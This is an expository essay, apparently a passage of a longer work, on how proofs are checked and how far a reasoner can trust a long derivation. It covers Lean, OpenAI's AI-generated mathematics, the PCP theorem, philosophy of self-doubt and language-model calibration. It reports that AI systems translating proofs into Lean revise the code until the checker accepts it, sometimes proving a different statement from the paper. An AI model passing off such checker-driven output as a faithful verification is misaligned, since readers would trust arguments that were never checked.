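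Authors can also add their own axioms, or use the keyword "sorry" to leave a gap in a proof. If an added axiom is inconsistent with the others, anything can be proved. These problems are easier to find than a wrong statement, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list shows whether the proof relies on "sorry".

Formalising a proof has traditionally taken a great deal of work. Thomas Hales and a large group of colleagues took from 2003 to 2014 to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. AI seems to be reducing this work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's figures for its September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. An internal model took about 88 hours to find the proof, and formalising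 and verifying it took another 17.

### When the checked proof is a different proof

OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof as a paper with accompanying Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that the code doesn't always prove what the paper claims.

They start with a much simpler example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. Their deliberately incorrect proof factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof even though the written argument was wrong.

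Two differences in the Navier–Stokes material are more technical. One estimate in the paper limits the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. For a bound involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues explain how this can happen. A system that has to turn a written proof into Lean code keeps revising the code until Lean accepts it. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system has to depart from it to succeed. Even if the proof is correct, the test doesn't require the system to follow it.

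They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Readers can therefore rely on the code to tell whether the theorem is true, provided that its final statement is correct, but if they want to understand the paper's argument or reuse one of its lemmas, they can't assume that Lean has checked it.

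Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose into a formal language can require resolving ambiguities that, in the worst case, even a halting oracle could not resolve. The result covers all possible texts, including very contrived ones, so it doesn't show that translating an ordinary paper is impossible. The examples are better evidence of what currently goes wrong.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

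On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and most results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

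Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results in the manuscripts were formalised in Lean. OpenAI warned in October that some of the results without formal proofs might contain problems. By contrast, the ten results it had published in August came with Lean proofs. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said it had helped to prepare those manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that it took responsibility for their correctness.

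Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 more, some to repair proofs and others to correct conditions or citations. Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this is weak evidence of the true error rate, because hardly anyone could have read more than a small part of the collection in a day.

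The number of attempts also matters. Suppose the model solved 400 of its 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but incorrect proof for 1% of the other 3,600. Those 36 false solutions would make up about one in twelve of its apparent successes. A Lean proof of the right statement would eliminate such errors. Without one, specialists have to find them by reading. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that correctness in research-level mathematics is hard to establish without expert review.

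No independent group seems to have checked the collection as a whole. OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the formalised share as about 42%. It quoted Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He is mainly concerned about the results that Lean has not checked, and he wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

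Poor writing makes the manuscripts slower to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them. But others found the work impressive, and Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era.

OpenAI announced a claim on 26 October that is even harder to assess. The company says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which is central to particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI has not released it. Five physicists are deciding what to do with it and say they first want to be convinced that it is correct. Until they publish it, other mathematicians can't look for errors or run a checker on it.

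### Checking a proof by reading a few symbols

A checker like Lean's kernel reads the whole proof. In 1992, Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several other computer scientists proved that any formal proof can be rewritten so that a checker can test it by reading only a fixed number of symbols, however long the proof is. This result is called the PCP theorem, short for "probabilistically checkable proof".

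The checker knows the statement and the maximum length of the original proof. It uses random numbers to choose a few places in the rewritten proof, reads the symbols there and accepts or rejects. If the author has correctly rewritten a valid proof, the checker always accepts. If the statement has no proof within the length limit, the checker rejects at least half the time, whatever the author has written. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting such a statement to less than one in a million. They read twenty times as many symbols as one check, but the number of symbols doesn't depend on the length of the proof.

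Someone who reads a few random lines of an ordinary proof can easily miss an error. If one line in 10,000 is wrong, reading 20 lines at random gives only a 0.2% chance of seeing it. The new encoding therefore has to spread the effect of any error over the whole text.

Polynomials are useful for this because two different ones can agree in only a few places. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so if we list their values at a million points, the lists differ in at least 999,900 places. We can use such a list to encode a proof. Changing even one line of the proof changes nearly the whole list, so reading a single random entry is almost certain to reveal the difference.

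The checker has no correct list to compare with, and a dishonest author might write down numbers that don't come from any polynomial. It therefore tests whether a few randomly chosen entries fit together as values of a polynomial should, and whether they satisfy equations that express the rules of proof. Most of the difficulty in proving the theorem is showing that a fixed number of readings is enough for both tests.

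The rewritten proof is longer than the original, and producing it takes at least as much work as reading the original, so the method saves time only for the checker. Practical versions of the method are useful when one computer has done a long calculation and many others need to confirm the result quickly, as in some cryptocurrency systems. These versions usually add cryptographic assumptions, partly to prevent the author from changing the proof after seeing which places the checker will read.

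The PCP theorem also applies only to proofs that are already fully formal. It could shorten the checking of a formal version of the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof, but not the work of producing that version. If the author had formalised the wrong statement, as in the twin prime example, every random check would still pass.

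## How confident should a reasoner be in its own long derivation?

A reasoner without a reliable checker has to decide for itself how far to trust a finished derivation. Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure* (2013), quotes John Locke's comparison of a long proof to a face reflected from one mirror to the next, a little dimmer each time. David Hume went much further in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), arguing that reasoners who fully allow for their own mistakes should end up believing nothing.

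### Hume's regress

In book 1, part 4, section 1 of the *Treatise*, Hume began by observing that people make mistakes even when applying the infallible rules of arithmetic. Someone who has finished a calculation should therefore trust the result only as far as their record with such calculations justifies. In this way, Hume wrote, "all knowledge degenerates into probability." He noted that merchants laid out their accounts so that mistakes would show up, rather than relying on an accountant's skill alone.

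He thought even the simplest sums were open to doubt. Nobody is completely certain of the total of a long column of figures, yet adding it up is only a series of small additions. If each of these were certain, the total would be too. This seems right, although the doubt about each addition can be tiny. Someone who is 90% sure of a total that took 1,000 additions, and thinks any slip would make it wrong, can be about 99.99% sure of each addition.

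Hume then applied the same doubt to the estimate, since a person's judgment of their own reliability may also be wrong. They should allow for that, then for mistakes in making that allowance, and so on. Hume claimed that each new doubt removes some of the remaining confidence, and that an infinite series of reductions would bring any finite amount to nothing. He thought people keep believing things anyway because the mind can't keep up such strained reflections, and he took this as evidence that belief depends more on feeling than on reasoning.

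The claim about infinitely many reductions is mistaken. If the successive doubts are d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and each removes that share of the remaining confidence, then

confidence = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × (1 − d₃) × …

| Successive doubts | Confidence after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 35% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the round) | 74% | 59% | 0 |
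| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (half as much each time) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

As long as no single doubt is 100%, the product stays above zero exactly when the doubts add up to a finite total. The doubts in the last row add up to 20%. Hume didn't show that a reasonable person's doubts shrink too slowly to have a finite total, which his argument needed.

Doubt also should not always lower a reasoner's confidence. As Schechter notes, people have no general reason to think that their confidence is too high rather than too low. Suppose someone estimates their error rate at 1% per step, so they give a 100-step derivation a 37% chance of containing no error. They then realize that the true rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. At those rates the chances are 61% and 22%, which average 41%, so doubting the estimate has made them slightly more confident.

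Rechecking a calculation can also raise confidence in it. Suppose someone multiplies 91 by 79, gets 7189, and knows that they get one such product in fifty wrong. They check the answer by casting out nines, and assume that a wrong answer passes this check one time in nine. If 7189 passes, their confidence should rise from 98% to 99.8%. If it fails, their confidence should fall almost to zero. They should expect it to pass about 98.2% of the time, so their average confidence after the check is still 98%, and they have no reason beforehand to expect the check to lower it. Hume observed that a mathematician becomes surer of a proof each time he goes over it.

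Hume's modest point still holds despite these objections. A finished derivation justifies only as much confidence as the reasoner's reliability allows, and a longer derivation normally justifies less.

### Long deductions from a single premise

This conflicts with single-premise closure, the principle that someone who knows a statement and competently deduces another from it also knows the second statement. Many philosophers find this principle obvious.

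The corresponding principle for several premises already faced an objection. Someone can reasonably believe of each ticket in a 1,000-ticket raffle that it will lose, but they can't reasonably conclude that all the tickets will lose, because one will win. Each premise has a small risk of being false, and those risks add up. This can't happen with a single premise, since a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it.

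Lasonen-Aarnio (2008), in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*, pointed out that this leaves out the risk in the deduction itself. People can deduce competently without being infallible. The risk of a mistake adds to the risk that the premise is false, and the total may be too high for knowledge even if each risk alone is acceptable.

In her example, a person believes they will be about 175.9 cm tall next week, but they have taken a hormone that has a 10% chance of making them grow by at least a centimetre before then. They correctly deduce from this belief that their height will be between 175 and 176 cm, although they had a 10% chance of deducing something that didn't follow. Suppose a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would avoid a false belief in at least 90% of similar situations, and a deduction counts as competent by the same standard. The premise and the deduction both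 just meet the standard, but the person gets both right in only 81% of situations and ends up with a false belief about their height in at least 18%. They therefore know the premise but not the conclusion.

Lasonen-Aarnio argues against restricting the principle to people who have no chance of making a mistake. She says we want to know how fallible people gain knowledge by deduction, and that a theory of perception covering only perfect perceivers would be just as unhelpful.

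Schechter asks what a person is justified in believing, which is closer to the question of how confident to be. He imagines someone who starts from one justified belief and makes an extremely long series of simple deductions, each from the conclusion of the one before. Every step is correct. But the person knows that people make slips, so they should think it likely that they have made one, and it would be irresponsible to believe the final conclusion. Since the first belief is justified and the last isn't, at least one of the simple, correct steps must have failed to preserve justification.

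Suppose a person is certain of the premise, has a 0.01% chance of making a mistake at each step, and is justified in believing something only if they should be at least 95% confident of it. If nothing else supports the conclusions, their confidence falls below 95% at step 513. This happens even though nothing is wrong with that step, because the accumulated risk of a mistake now exceeds 5%.

This is harder to reconcile with standard probability theory than the raffle is. The theory allows many premises that are each probable to together entail an improbable conclusion, but a conclusion that follows from a single premise must be at least as probable as that premise.

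### Can people doubt their own reasoning?

Timothy Williamson's work suggests one way to resist the argument. The person at the end of the long deduction may be justified in believing the conclusion but not in believing that they are justified. Schechter answers with a case from Adam Elga. A pilot works out which way to turn, then learns that the plane is high enough that lack of oxygen could impair her arithmetic without her noticing. Even if she has calculated correctly, turning the plane without checking would be irresponsible. This strongly suggests that doubts about her reasoning should affect her confidence in the answer, not only her opinion of how she reached it.

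In Williamson's own theory, whether a person knows something depends on whether they could easily have been wrong. *Epistemic closure under deductive inference* (2013) argues that the theory allows basic inferences to extend knowledge because it treats knowledge as infallible, but that this also causes serious difficulties for the theory.

Another objection is that people can't coherently distrust their own basic rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains that a person who doubts their own judgment has to use that judgment to do so. David Lewis compared this to a consumer magazine that rates consumer magazines and recommends a rival over itself. Readers who trust its ratings would have to stop trusting them. Schechter isn't sure what is wrong with this argument, but he points out that it doesn't address the main risk in a long deduction.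 A person may fully trust a rule and still worry that they misapplied it at line 400 because they were tired.

The last objection Schechter considers resembles Hume's regress. If people should allow for mistakes whenever they use a rule, they should also allow for mistakes when they use the rules for making those allowances. They could then never simply follow a rule, and reasoning would be impossible. Schechter replies that checking takes time and effort and can introduce errors of its own, so people should check as much as is reasonable given their time and ability. How much checking a person should do therefore depends on these resources as well as their evidence.

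Schoenfield (2022) is more pessimistic about finding a rule for when to give in to doubt. People who doubt a belief consider how things look without it, and sometimes keep believing it anyway. Schoenfield argues that rational deliberation aimed at truth can't settle whether they should keep it. Someone with a long record of checked calculations is better placed than most, because the record at least gives them an error rate to start from.

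### A defence of closure

*In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* replies to Lasonen-Aarnio and Schechter. It describes a logician, Beth, and a rival who has secretly had a chip put in Beth's brain. Whenever Beth starts a deduction, the chip has a 90% chance of making her reason badly. One morning it fails to switch on, and she correctly deduces Q from a premise P that she knows. Intuitively, she now knows Q, even though she was very likely to make a mistake.

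On this view, Beth was lucky to reason well, but that kind of luck doesn't prevent knowledge. A man who happens to overhear his boss planning to fire him is lucky to have found out, but he still knows. Luck prevents knowledge when it makes a belief true by accident. For example, someone driving through a district full of fake barns may happen to look at the only real one and believe it is a barn. Beth's belief isn't like that, because P implies Q, so Q is at least as likely to be true as P.

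The paper uses the limits of memory to explain Schechter's case. Suppose Sue makes one short deduction every ten years. By the time she makes the next one, she only dimly remembers making the last, so she has lost some of her justification. The loss comes from the time between deductions, not from the deductions themselves. Someone who makes a deduction every second loses far less each time, but the losses still add up over a long enough series.

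Memory is probably not the whole explanation. Someone who writes down every line has much less to remember but should still expect a slip somewhere in ten thousand lines. The paper leaves open whether awareness of one's own fallibility reduces justification during a single competent step, as Schechter's argument requires.

The defence of Beth doesn't settle how confident a reasoner should be, even if it is right about knowledge, because it relies on the fact that P implies Q, which a fallible reasoner can't take for granted. If Beth learned about the chip but not whether it had switched on, she should think there was only a 10% chance that she had reasoned normally. An observer who can see that her deduction is valid may say that she was right, but Beth is in the same position as anyone who has finished a long derivation and can't tell on their own whether it contains a mistake.

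### Mathematicians as noisy machines

Most formal theories of logical uncertainty leave out slips in the reasoner's own deductions. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (Wolpert and Kinney, 2020) instead models the community of mathematicians as a computer whose steps are partly random.

The machine keeps a list of open questions and a list of accepted claims. In each round it adds questions, tries to answer some of them and moves any answers to the list of claims. The possible answers are that a sentence is a theorem, is refutable, is undecidable or isn't a proper sentence. The machine can make mistakes and withdraw claims, though Wolpert and Kinney think withdrawals would be extremely rare in a realistic model of mathematicians. They assume that the probabilities of the machine's answers converge as it keeps running. Each question then has an "answer distribution", which gives the probability of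 each answer that mathematicians might eventually reach.

They use the model to explain why several arguments for a theorem are better than one. Suppose a mathematician is 50% confident in a conjecture. She thinks a certain kind of supporting argument would turn up 90% of the time if the conjecture were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Finding one such argument raises her confidence to 75%. A second, independent one raises it to 90%, and a third to 96%. But if all three rely on the same doubtful lemma, the second and third add much less.

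The model also justifies reasoning backwards from consequences, which philosophers call abduction. If conjecture A makes conjecture B more probable, then learning that B is true makes A more probable. For example, suppose A is 50% likely, and B is 90% likely if A is true and 50% likely if A is false. Proving B raises the probability of A to about 64%. This is how checking a theorem's consequences can make people more confident in it.

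These conclusions follow from ordinary probability theory and don't depend on the details of the machine. To apply them, Wolpert and Kinney assume that mathematicians' present beliefs already match the answers their successors will eventually give. This assumption is very generous, and without it the model can't be used to determine how much to trust a particular proof. The model does precisely describe reasoners who are unsure of theorems because their own deductions are unreliable.

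### Belief in a network of claims

Mathematicians are often almost certain of long proofs, even though Henri Poincaré, one of the greatest of them, claimed he couldn't add without making mistakes. If a proof were a single chain of steps, people should have little confidence in long ones. For such a chain, *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) calculates that a language model that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 0.004% chance of completing a 1,000-step argument without error.

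Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, explain confidence in a long proof by how its claims are linked. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a single chain of 20 steps contains an error 18% of the time. Two independent 10-step arguments for the same conclusion both contain an error only 0.9% of the time.

They studied 48 proofs written with the proof assistant Coq and four works written without one: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. They turned each into a network linking every claim to the claims it depends on. A few claims had hundreds of times as many others depending on them as the average claim did.

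They then simulated a reader who keeps reconsidering one claim at a time. The reader starts with a mild tendency, set at 75% in the main examples, to accept each claim. The reader becomes more likely to accept a claim after accepting the claims linked to it, and less likely after rejecting them. Support can pass up from the axioms by deduction or down from the consequences by abduction. The reader's degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time they accept it.

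At high error rates the reader remained uncertain, but when the error rate fell to very roughly 10% per link, belief rose sharply across much of the network. Viteri and DeDeo compare this to a phase transition, such as a cooling metal becoming magnetic. Support weakens along any one path, but in a densely linked network the number of paths grows quickly enough to compensate. The following table gives some of their results at an error rate of 1%. The last column applies the exponential model to a single chain with as many steps as the network has claims.

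| Work | Claims in the network | Belief in the final theorem | Chance that a single chain has no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (Coq) | 28,984 | over 99.9% | practically 0 |
| Four-colour theorem (Coq) | 12,407 | 98.9% | practically 0 |
| Algorithm for greatest common divisors (Coq) | 10,792 | 93.2% | practically 0 |
| Euclid's geometry (Greek text) | 475 | over 99.9% | 0.8% |
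| Spinoza's *Ethics* | 572 | 90.6% | 0.3% |
| Wiles's proof | 142 | 94.1% | 24% |

Wiles's proof may score lower partly because he wrote for experts, so he didn't cite common lemmas every time he used them. This leaves fewer links for support to pass through.

Proofs also tend to consist of tightly linked groups of claims. In the model, a reader can become confident in one group while still doubting the rest of the proof.

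When the simulated reader relied much more heavily on abduction than on deduction, or the reverse, its belief in the theorem sometimes fell. A reader who judges everything by its consequences depends on their opinion of the final theorem, so if they doubt it, even excellent axioms can't convince them.

Viteri and DeDeo stress that they are describing how people come to believe proofs, not whether they should. An invalid proof might have many plausible consequences and produce the same rapid rise in confidence. They suggest comparing their networks with networks built from invalid proofs to see whether serious errors leave a different pattern of links.

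Another reason not to treat the high figures as the chance that a proof is correct is that, in the model, each accepted premise adds support to a claim, as an independent argument would. In a real proof, a step usually needs all its premises, so one false premise can invalidate it. A theorem used in 200 later results has had 200 opportunities to produce an obvious contradiction, and its survival is evidence that it is true. But it is much weaker evidence that every line of the proof is correct. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can therefore be more confident than someone who needs the proof to be valid.

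### What calibration would require of a language model

A reasoner is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the conclusions to which it gives a probability of 80% should be true. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a model that is right only half the time is still perfectly calibrated if it gives each of its conclusions a probability of 50%.

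A calibrated model should become less confident as a derivation gets longer and its accuracy falls. In the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 could add about 2,176 numbers and still be right 80% of the time. If its error rate per step was constant, it should have been about 89% confident in its total after half as many numbers and 95% confident after 500. A model with the same error rate that reported 95% confidence at every length would be underconfident below 500 numbers and overconfident above 500.

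Average calibration on a test that mixes short and long derivations can hide overconfidence on the long ones. Suppose a model gets all of 100 short derivations right and 60 of 100 long ones, and reports 80% confidence every time. Its average confidence matches its average accuracy, but it is underconfident by 20 points on the short derivations and overconfident by 20 on the long ones. Calibration figures for reasoning models are therefore informative about long derivations only if researchers report them separately for each length. Accuracy figures alone aren't enough either, because two models with the same error rate may differ greatly in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy.

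Failure to correct a mistake isn't direct evidence of overconfidence. When Serval altered Qwen3-8B's past answer, the model kept counting from the wrong number in every run. It may have had no indication that anything was wrong, or it may have been following an instruction to keep counting. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by asking for the probability that each count is correct and checking whether it drops after the alteration.

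Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by running it several times and measuring how often the answers agree. Like voting, this fails when the model keeps making the same mistake, because a wrong answer then gets a high confidence estimate.

A calibrated model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain, that is, to answer "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *m* points and abstaining earns nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right gains on average by answering only if

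p > m/(1 + m)

Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it should always guess. If they lose 9 points, it should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. A model that makes errors at a rate of 0.1% per step and never recovers from them should then answer only if its derivation has at most 105 steps. A penalty of 99 points reduces the limit to 10 steps. So a model that stops answering on long problems may be able to finish them but correctly judge that the risk of error is too high. Researchers who compare how often models abstain need to know what penalty the models were told to expect.

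### Systems that answer only when they are right

An extreme version of this policy is never to give a wrong answer. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that such a system has a limitation that doesn't come from slips at all. Their paper appeared at the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC). It is purely theoretical and uses three strict definitions:

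- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain whenever it likes.
- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate. They may be mistaken.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person can give a provably correct solution.

No system can meet all three conditions. The proof concerns the task of deciding whether a program always stops, whatever its input. Call the AI system A. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G whose input consists of a program P and a record of A's computation. G does the following:

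1. It checks whether the record really is a possible run of A examining P. If it isn't, G stops.
2. If the record ends with the verdict that P always stops, G runs P on the same input that G received and then outputs something different from P's output.
3. If the record ends in any other way, G stops.

If A is accurate, G always stops. The only step of G that could run forever is running P, and G runs P only after A has correctly found that P always stops.

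But A can never report that G always stops. If it did, we could give G a copy of itself and the record of that verdict as input. G would then have to run itself on this same input and output something different from its own output, which is impossible. An accurate system therefore has to abstain. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that G always stops, so A doesn't reason at human level by this definition.

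The argument closely resembles Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the program D that defeats any method of computing coherent probabilities. The argument doesn't depend on the length of the derivation. The proof people can give is short, and A could carry out every step perfectly and still have to abstain. Lowering A's error rate wouldn't help. Training a new version to recognise G wouldn't help either, because the same construction produces another program that defeats the new version.

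Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit, which separates length from difficulty even more clearly. For any number of steps T, they construct a program that doesn't stop within T steps. People who trust A can prove this with a proof that stays the same size however large T is, but A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. This is because the program runs A to predict whether the program will stop in time, and stops as soon as A answers that it won't, so any early answer would be false.

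The term "human-level" makes the comparison with people sound more equal than it is. People prove that G always stops by assuming that A is accurate, and their proof fails if that assumption is wrong. Nothing in the argument prevents A from proving that G always stops if A is accurate, but A can't drop the condition. If a computer could simulate a person's reasoning, a similar program would defeat that person. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they note that a system with this limitation could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

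They extend the result to systems that are allowed some errors. Such a system may answer at random, and counts as calibrated if its probability of saying that a program stops is within 25 percentage points of the program's actual probability of stopping. The same must hold when it says that a program doesn't stop. For every such system that always finishes its own computation, some program stops with at least 99% probability, but the system always abstains on it. The proof uses a program that runs the system repeatedly to estimate how likely the system is to give a particular answer.

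This is much stricter than ordinary calibration, because the system has to be nearly right about every program. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance, even if some of those forecasts were poor. The theorem doesn't rule out a language model that is calibrated in this ordinary sense on the derivations people ask it to produce.
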